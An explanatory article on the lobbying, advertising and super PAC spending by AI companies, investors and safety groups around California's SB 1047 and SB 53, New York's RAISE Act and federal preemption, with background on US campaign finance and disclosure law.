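# Industry-funded campaigns and political spending against AI safety regulation

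## The laws in dispute and the legal routes for political money

Since 2024, AI companies, their investors and their trade groups have spent heavily to stop, weaken or override laws on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Donors who want such laws have spent heavily in response, and one of the largest, Anthropic, is itself an AI company. The dispute has taken place in the California and New York legislatures, Congress, the institutions of the European Union and, in 2026, the American elections.

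The laws concern frontier AI models, the most capable general AI systems of their time. "Most capable" is hard to enforce as a legal test, so lawmakers usually define these models by the computing power or money used to train them. California's two main bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, both set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, and SB 1047 also required a training cost of more than $100 million. The EU's AI Act covers a wider class, general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into many products. It imposes heavier duties for the most powerful of them, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these.

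A frontier-AI bill puts safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. A developer may have to publish a safety plan describing how it tests a model for catastrophic dangers (help with making a biological weapon is the usual example) and what it will do if it finds one. It may also have to report serious incidents to a government office within days, or let outside auditors check whether it follows its own plan. Some bills add liability, letting a state's attorney general sue a developer that breaks the rules. SB 1047 would have imposed all of these duties. The laws that California and New York later passed mainly require published plans and incident reports, and are enforced with fines.

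In Washington, the dispute has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The best-known proposal was a moratorium, a ban on state AI laws for a fixed period.

| Fight | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | February to September 2024 | The legislature passed it in August; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September |
| SB 53, California | January to September 2025 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; it took effect on 1 January 2026 |
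| RAISE Act, New York | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to soften it; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal moratorium | From May 2025 | The House passed a ten-year version; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, and several other attempts at preemption had failed by July 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | From August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force in August 2024; the duties on these models began on 2 August 2025 and the power to enforce them a year later |
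| US elections | March to November 2026 | Rival AI-funded networks spent for and against candidates in the primaries and in the general election of 3 November |

### Who is spending

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the largest super PAC network in favour of light AI rules and a single national standard. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (June 2026) identifies the network's main funders as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. OpenAI also lobbies Congress under its own name. Meta funds super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, and both Meta and Google back another that works on California's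 legislative races. Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that invests in start-ups, rallied founders against SB 1047 in 2024. Trade associations such as TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association lobby for their members.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI staff. In February 2026 it announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the central nonprofit in Public First, the network that opposes Leading the Future. The safety groups are older and smaller. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode were among the sponsors of SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI.

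The labels "for regulation" and "against regulation" describe the two camps poorly. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that Leading the Future supported the final, softened RAISE Act while spending about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had pushed for a stronger version. Brad Carson, the head of Public First Action, told CNBC that he could accept preemption if Congress first wrote a comprehensive federal law. Commercial motives are hard to separate from convictions because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors.

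### Lobbying and trade associations

A company may spend as much as it likes on lobbying Congress directly. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires registration and reporting but does not limit the lobbying itself, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2018) explains. Under the current thresholds, given in the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with lobbyists on its staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. A lobbyist is someone who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A chief executive who flies in to see six senators will normally fall below the 20% threshold, so the company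 need not list her as a lobbyist.

Federal lobbying reports are due every quarter, about three weeks after the quarter ends. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* gave 21 April 2025 as the deadline for January to March. The reports list the amount spent, the lobbyists and the bills or subjects they worked on. They do not have to name the legislators the lobbyists met or state which side of a bill the client took. A company that lobbies on AI, tax and privacy reports one total for all three. The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts only contacts with officials and the work behind those contacts, so it leaves out a television campaign urging voters to call their senator. California and New York keep separate registers for state lobbying, and in Brussels lobbyists declare their yearly costs in the EU's Transparency Register.

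Companies can also lobby indirectly, through trade associations. Most of these are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code and may lobby without limit, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal analysis written for Congress. Members can pay dues of any size. The association reports its own lobbying total, but it has to name a member in its lobbying disclosures only if that member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively helps plan or supervise the lobbying. Official guidance treats paying dues, attending a general meeting or answering a questionnaire as passive, and sitting on the committee that decides on lobbying as active. Congress has also used spending laws to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, from making companies disclose their dues.

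### Advertising, nonprofits and research grants

Issue advertising argues about a policy, or praises or attacks a politician, without telling anyone how to vote. Anyone can pay for it, in any amount, except that foreign nationals may not buy election-related advertising. Most of it is never reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. The exception is the "electioneering communication", a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that names a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Once a buyer spends more than $10,000 on these in a year, the buyer must file a report by the following day, according to the FEC's *Other filers*. The definition excludes online advertisements. Broadcasters and cable operators must keep public files on the political advertising they sell, so there is some record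 of a television campaign about AI even when the FEC has none, though the name on file is the buyer's, and the buyer is often a nonprofit.

That nonprofit is typically a 501(c)(4), which tax law calls a "social welfare" organisation. Individuals and companies may give it any amount. It may lobby without limit, and it may work on elections as long as that is not its primary activity. Nobody has set a percentage for "primary". *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the tax authorities have indicated a ceiling of 50% of total activity, while more cautious readings set it at 30% or 40%. Congress has for years barred the Treasury from spending money on clearer rules.

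A 501(c)(4) nonprofit files a public yearly tax return, Form 990, that does not reveal its donors. Since 2020 it has not had to give their names to the IRS either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025), though it must keep them on file in case the IRS asks. If the nonprofit buys advertisements that call for a candidate's election or defeat, it must report them to the FEC and name those who gave more than $200 to further such spending. Court rulings in 2018 and 2020 widened that duty, but donors who give for general purposes can still remain anonymous.

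Think tanks and university centres are usually 501(c)(3) charities, which face the tightest limits but have the largest tax advantage, since donors can deduct their gifts. These charities may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work. Those that choose to have their lobbying measured by spending can use 20% of their first $500,000 for lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year, without paying a penalty tax. But Chung notes that nonpartisan analysis and research might not count as lobbying. A charity can therefore give legislators a study concluding that an AI bill would harm start-ups without using its lobbying allowance, provided the study sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. Public charities do not have to publish their donors' names, but private foundations, which supply much of the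 money for AI safety research, must list their grants.

### Gifts to candidates, and what changed in 2010

Direct gifts to candidates are the most tightly controlled route. In the 2026 cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately. A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate. But it may set up an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary gifts from staff and shareholders and can give up to $5,000 per candidate per election. Candidates' regular reports to the FEC name everyone who gives more than $200. State rules differ. California, for example, lets companies give to candidates for state office within limits.

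No such ceiling applies to independent expenditures, meaning money spent to elect or defeat a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Individuals have been free to spend money this way since the Supreme Court decided *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. Companies and unions could not use their own funds for it until 21 January 2010, when the Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. According to the FEC's summary, the majority held that independent spending does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", which removed the main ground for a ban. The Court kept the ban on company contributions to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules.

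Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (26 March 2010), a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to groups that pool money. It held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently. It therefore struck down the $5,000 limit on what a donor could give such a group each year, but upheld the requirements to register and name donors. A lower court had taken the opposite view in the same case, finding, according to the FEC's account, that nominally independent groups close to the parties were well placed to sell access to politicians. Whether independent spending can corrupt is still disputed. In July 2010 the FEC confirmed that these committees, known as super PACs, could take unlimited sums. Before 2010, Brockman could have bought advertisements alone, but Andreessen Horowitz could not have spent company money on them, and the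 two could not have pooled millions in one committee.

Individuals, companies, unions and other committees may give to a super PAC without limit. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors as barred from giving. The ban on contractors matters because the AI industry sells to federal agencies. Super PACs name their donors in quarterly or monthly reports, with extra reports around elections. But they must report spending on a race within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last weeks before a vote.

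This route depends on the super PAC being independent, which has become harder to police. The Congressional Research Service describes a complex three-part test for coordination and says that coordination is difficult to prove in practice. The FEC has also narrowed what counts as coordination. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticises an FEC opinion that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, but Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, advised clients that the existing prohibition on coordination still applies to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s.

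The FEC needs at least four commissioners to enforce that prohibition, and it has had fewer since the end of April 2025. It therefore could not approve an enforcement action at any point in the 2026 campaign. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that by 2 December the agency had two commissioners and more than 300 pending cases, nearly a third of which were approaching the five-year limit for bringing them. Committees still had to file their reports, which remained public.

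### Ten million dollars by two routes

Suppose an AI company gives a super PAC $10 million on 15 October to spend on the 2026 elections. The super PAC buys advertisements against a House candidate, and within a day anyone can look up how much it spent and against whom. However, voters might not learn the company's name until a month after they vote. The FEC's *July Quarterly Report notice for congressional committees, PACs and parties (2026)* (2026) shows that the last report before the election covers gifts up to 14 October, and the next is due on 3 December. If the company gave the money one day earlier, its name would be public by 22 October, twelve days before the election.

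Now suppose the company gives the same $10 million to a 501(c)(4), for general purposes and without announcing it. The nonprofit spends $4 million on online advertisements about the dangers of a patchwork of state laws, $1 million on lobbying Congress and $1 million on a grant to a think tank. It gives the remaining $4 million to a super PAC. The nonprofit's election work is therefore 40% of its spending, under the usual ceiling.

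The advertisements carry the nonprofit's name. The nonprofit discloses its lobbying total for October to December in January 2027, and the grant on its tax return, which may not be due until November 2027 if it gets an extension. The super PAC reports a $4 million gift from the nonprofit. The company's name appears in none of these places. If the company had told the nonprofit to pass the money on, both could have broken the federal ban on giving in another's name, but an outsider would have had little chance of finding out.

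Both camps have organisations of this second kind. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, alongside its super PACs. Public First Action does not disclose its donors either, and the public knows of Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic announced it. A spokesman told CNBC the gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy and could not be used for political purposes. Carson said employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given, but did not name them.

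## The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors, the outside groups that help shape a bill and campaign for it, were the Center for AI Safety, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Leading the Future did not yet exist, and the bill's opponents relied on letters, public appeals and lobbyists.

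### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

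The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

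Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, which safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. Developers chose the details but had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and follow it. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they also had to hire an independent auditor every year. They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

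If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

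### How the amendments changed it

The bill was amended many times, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last amendments to 19 and 22 August. The most important changes followed a letter of 23 July in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. Under the version then in print, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. It said its own safety policy had taken months to draft and still proved ambiguous in many places when first applied to a product. It wanted companies to write their own protocols, and the state to mainly punish those that failed to publish or follow them or lied about them. Courts would consider the quality of a company's protocol if a catastrophe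 occurred.

| Anthropic's request | The final bill |
|---|---|
| No penalties for weak safety practices before any harm or imminent danger | Mostly met, but the attorney general could still seek a court order earlier |
| Weigh the protocol's quality in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Met, but an existing state agency took over some of its powers, alongside a nine-member board |
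| Remove criminal penalties and the term "perjury" | Met |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Met |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | The $10 million figure only |
| Remove the identity checks on cloud customers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not met; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
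| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Not met |

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings Institution analysis, calls the change to enforcement the most significant amendment and says it greatly reduced the bill's protective power. But the analysis overstates the change by saying the attorney general could sue only once harm was imminent or had happened. In the final text, that condition applies to penalties but not to court orders.

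In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It wrote that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain of this. Supporters often call the letter an endorsement, which slightly overstates Anthropic's support.

### The campaign from March to September

Trade associations were the first to oppose the bill. On 11 March the Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would limit competition and slow innovation. In May SIIA (2024), the software industry's association, and its allies predicted in a coalition letter that the bill's computing thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill on 21 May, 32 to 1.

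Venture investors joined the campaign when the bill was before the Assembly. On 19 June Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of its partners. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to burden smaller rivals, and asked readers to telephone their Assembly members. The same week, Y Combinator circulated a letter against the bill. More than 130 start-up founders signed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

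Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that the company objected that the bill demanded safety tests for which no agreed benchmarks existed and placed "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers. Meta had a direct interest because it gives away its Llama models for others to download and modify. Google warned legislators that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The Markup noted that Meta, Google and Microsoft said little about the whistleblower protections in their long letters.

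Wiener (2024) answered the investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He accused both firms of spreading falsehoods and complained that neither had sent him detailed amendments, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023. a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer, which was much more careful than the June interview. Four days later NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee to oppose the bill.

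Several California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, though members of Congress do not often intervene against a bill in their own state's legislature. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August to oppose it. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged. The Appropriations Committee amended and passed it that day. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill and praised its whistleblower protections. They still opposed it, arguing that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a law and that the bill put speculative misuse ahead of scams and fake pornography. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a separate statement against it.

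OpenAI (2024) publicly opposed the bill on 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. It argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that federal policies would work better than "a patchwork of state laws". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He was nearly right, since the company mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general and the new board only to argue that the federal government should handle such work.

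By then the bill's opponents were citing one another. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of a16z's campaign, describes how Pelosi cited the House members and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose start-up a16z had funded, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. Several of the authorities cited against the bill therefore relied on the same few arguments.

The bill also had prominent supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than a hundred researchers at leading AI companies backed it, several of them against their employers' position. On 23 August, former OpenAI employees sent Newsom and legislative leaders the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

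The last phase of the campaign targeted Newsom, who at an AI event in May had warned legislators against overregulation but also said that California had "an obligation to lead". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists eight groups that asked him for a veto, including the Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council. NetChoice (2024), another of the eight, accepted that the amendments were made in good faith but argued that the state should regulate misuse rather than model development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to Newsom.

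The private lobbying is less well documented. Lovely reports that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, says the investor Ron Conway also lobbied against it. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Both accounts are partisan, and neither gives a figure for the lobbying. California's filings do not either, because, like the federal reports, they give only a quarterly total, not a sum for each bill.

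### Four disputed claims

Brookings checked four of the opponents' claims against the bill. The bill's text kept changing, so a fair test has to compare each claim with the version that existed when opponents made it.

Midha falsely told readers in June that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for the dangerous purposes the bill listed. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as short of full or practical certainty. In its August letter, a16z quoted that definition and made the better complaint that the bill did not specify how far short of certainty a developer could stop. Legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of case law. Brookings thinks Midha's false claim probably helped bring about the change, which made the duty clearer and probably weaker.

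The claim about prison came from Y Combinator, whose letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something one knows is false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. In August a16z conceded most of this and argued instead that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and might face charges for leaving something out. Brookings notes a related worry that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the provision, though perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer. The final bill replaced the perjury penalty with civil liability.

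The opponents had a better case against the shutdown rule. Anyone can download a copy of an open model, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. Li argued in *Fortune* in August that the rule would therefore devastate open-source AI. Wiener had already told Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July that the rule had never applied to copies outside a developer's control, and that an amendment of 20 June had made this "crystal clear".

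The amended text left unclear whether a developer had to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded. It required the developer to be able to shut down "a covered model", with no qualification, and all "derivatives" under its control. It counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the second phrase implied that downloaded copies were exempt, but the first could be read to cover them. Brookings calls the question ambiguous, and a16z had pointed to this gap on 2 August. Wiener still told Lofgren on 11 August, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the bill was clear. The final amendments limited the rule to models "controlled by a developer".

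The most widespread claim was that the bill covered start-ups. In the spring this was somewhat plausible as a prediction, because the bill's threshold then depended only on computing power, and computing gets cheaper. By mid-June the $100 million cost test had largely resolved this concern. If the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, a model trained with that much computing would no longer be covered.

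In August a16z said that early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. It cited several that had raised more than that from investors, but raising that much is not the same as spending it on computing for one model. The firm also wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings attributes this claim to a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer, although the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost at the time. However, the rule applied only from 3 × 10^25 operations, and the three existing models that a16z named as exceeding that level came from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

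Wiener also made errors, but his understated the bill's reach. He wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Three weeks later, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and Brookings confirms that earlier versions of the bill included that power.

### The opponents' better objections

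Even if the bill did not cover start-ups, it could have hurt them through the open models they build on. The final text required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models too, unless someone else's fine-tuning was extensive enough to create a new covered model. Midha compared this to holding a carmaker liable for crashes in cars that drivers had altered. Open-source developers faced a real risk, because a jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous model was unreasonable if its safeguards were easy to remove. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person could strip them from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company like Meta might then stop releasing its best models, and start-ups would lose access to them.

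Anthropic accepted the principle of shared liability because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, while a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product. Such training works less well for open models because users can remove it. Brookings adds that existing law already allows negligence claims against developers, so the bill may have changed less than either side thought. a16z disputed this, noting that contracts usually shield software companies from claims for purely economic loss. But a contract with a customer would not bind the victims of an attack.

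The thresholds were a separate problem because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. SIIA and its allies argued in May that a small model could be riskier than a large one, so the bill would burden careful developers of large models while missing reckless developers of small ones. Midha asked whether training costs included data, salaries and earlier training runs. The final text settled the first two questions by counting only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices when training began. But a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year from 2027, which made it harder for companies to plan, even with the $100 million floor.

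Another concern was the discretion the bill gave officials. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in industries with settled practices, but frontier AI developers had few. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach" even as it leaned towards supporting the bill. Auditors would also have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic thought these burdens were manageable if the state used its powers with restraint, but a company deciding where to invest could not count on such restraint.

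Finally, a16z argued that the bill could be challenged under the US Constitution, which limits how far a state may burden commerce beyond its borders. Wiener had said that the bill applied to developers doing business in California, but its definition of a developer does not include this condition, even in the final text.

### The rival polls

Both camps claimed public support. In June, Playbook's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that 77% of likely voters backed the bill in a David Binder Research survey. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, had commissioned the survey.

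Opponents released their own poll. The blog Astral Codex Ten criticises its wording, caricaturing the question as whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation and create a giant bureaucracy. Supporters then worked with critics of the bill on a question that both sides could accept as fair. On that question, 62% of Californians supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

The 15-point drop from the sponsor's figure suggests that wording mattered, although the polls also differed in timing and perhaps in whom they sampled. Few respondents are likely to have known the bill well, so they learned much of what they knew about it from the question. That makes the jointly worded poll the best of the three, and it still showed a majority of more than two to one.

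### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day. Those totals come from the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the Assembly roll call on FastDemocracy's page of the same title also shows 48 in favour. Astral Codex Ten gives 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown since May, when only one member voted no.

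Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. His stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone actually held this view, since most critics had complained that the bill might reach small developers, and supporters had narrowed it to reassure them. But SIIA and its allies had made nearly the same point about small models in May, while also objecting to the cost to responsible developers of large ones. Newsom's reasoning called for a broader law, while most of the companies that had asked for the veto wanted a narrower one or no California law at all. His stated reason doesn't show whether their lobbying decided the matter. On the day of the veto, he also announced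 a group of experts, with Fei-Fei Li listed first, to advise the state on AI rules.

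## How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were weakened before taking effect

The experts Newsom appointed after his veto published their final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed, including outside assessment of developers' safety work and whistleblower protections, though Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the report hardly discussed legal liability. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The new bill did not require developers to be able to shut models down, did not ban the release of dangerous models and did not make developers liable for catastrophes. Companies had much less to fear from it than from SB 1047 but still lobbied to cut it back.

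### What SB 53 lost between July and September

The draft that reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, they would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These included any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The draft also protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting dangers. The committee then added yearly audits by outside firms, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, and exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

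The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides behind closed doors which bills reach the floor, released SB 53 on 29 August without the audits and with the revenue test raised to $500 million. A second round of amendments followed on 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited the whistleblower protection to employees who work on critical safety risks, which excluded contractors. They also allowed developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used in-house, instead of publishing their assessments as the July draft had required.

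The second round also narrowed the reporting rules, so that developers had to report the theft of a model's weights only if it resulted in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. A report made only after someone is hurt has therefore lost most of its value as a warning.

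One change made SB 53 stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the final version lowered the threshold for deaths or injuries to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the number 100 came from.

### Who asked for the changes

In its second analysis, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence that lobbying changed the text, although the committee did not say which group wanted each edit.

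Some of the requests were public. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took the position "oppose unless amended", in effect offering to drop their opposition in return for edits. In a joint letter, they thanked Wiener for recent amendments and asked for more, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also complained that the revenue test exempted small firms with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The three groups had made the same point about SB 1047.

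On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a much narrower provision, under which a state office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is about as strict.

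The private talks are harder to trace. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics all took part. Mebust said that Wiener talked with TechNet and that Anthropic gave "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, told the news outlet that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower rules because they feared for their trade secrets and reputations. But when reporters asked who had wanted which edits, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate released letters sent to its committees but withheld any correspondence with Wiener himself, as California's open-records law for the legislature allows.

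Anthropic's role is ambiguous. It was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, and it wrote to legislators that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. In 2024 it had unsuccessfully asked them to exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules and allow 15 days for incident reports. SB 53 did both, but the 15-day limit was already in the July draft, and the public records do not show whether Anthropic repeated either request. San Francisco Public Press (2026), citing state filings, reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, though some of that money may have gone toward other bills.

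The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September. At the time, the law fully covered five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), still required these companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, and it let the attorney general fine them for breaking it. Most of them had previously published such policies voluntarily and could drop them whenever they liked. The law's whistleblower rules cover a safety employee who has good reason to believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. That is slightly more protection than San Francisco Public Press suggests when it describes the rules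 as mostly useless before harm occurs. Smaller dangers do not qualify unless the company has also broken the law's other rules.

### The RAISE Act passes, and waits

In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the first draft included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators removed both before the vote. Bores's office thought existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025.

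Two days earlier the AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and academic institutions, had written to the legislature's leaders to oppose the bill. The group argued that developers who give a model away cannot control what others do with it, so the bill would effectively ban releasing large open models in New York. This was its stronger argument, as it had been for the opponents of SB 1047. The letter also objected to the bill's reliance on "untested concepts" such as whether a developer could have foreseen and prevented a misuse, though courts have used similar tests in negligence cases for generations. The trade association NetChoice asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto the same month.

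Hochul did not decide on the RAISE Act until December. In California the governor can only sign or veto a bill like this, so bargaining over its text has to end when legislators vote, whereas in New York much of it starts then. The New York legislature can hold a bill for months after passing it, and the governor's time to act runs only from the day she formally receives it. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* dates the RAISE Act's enrolment, a last formality before delivery, to 9 December, although newspapers had described the bill as sitting on Hochul's desk. The governor can also sign on the condition that legislators agree to pass a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first, the following year.

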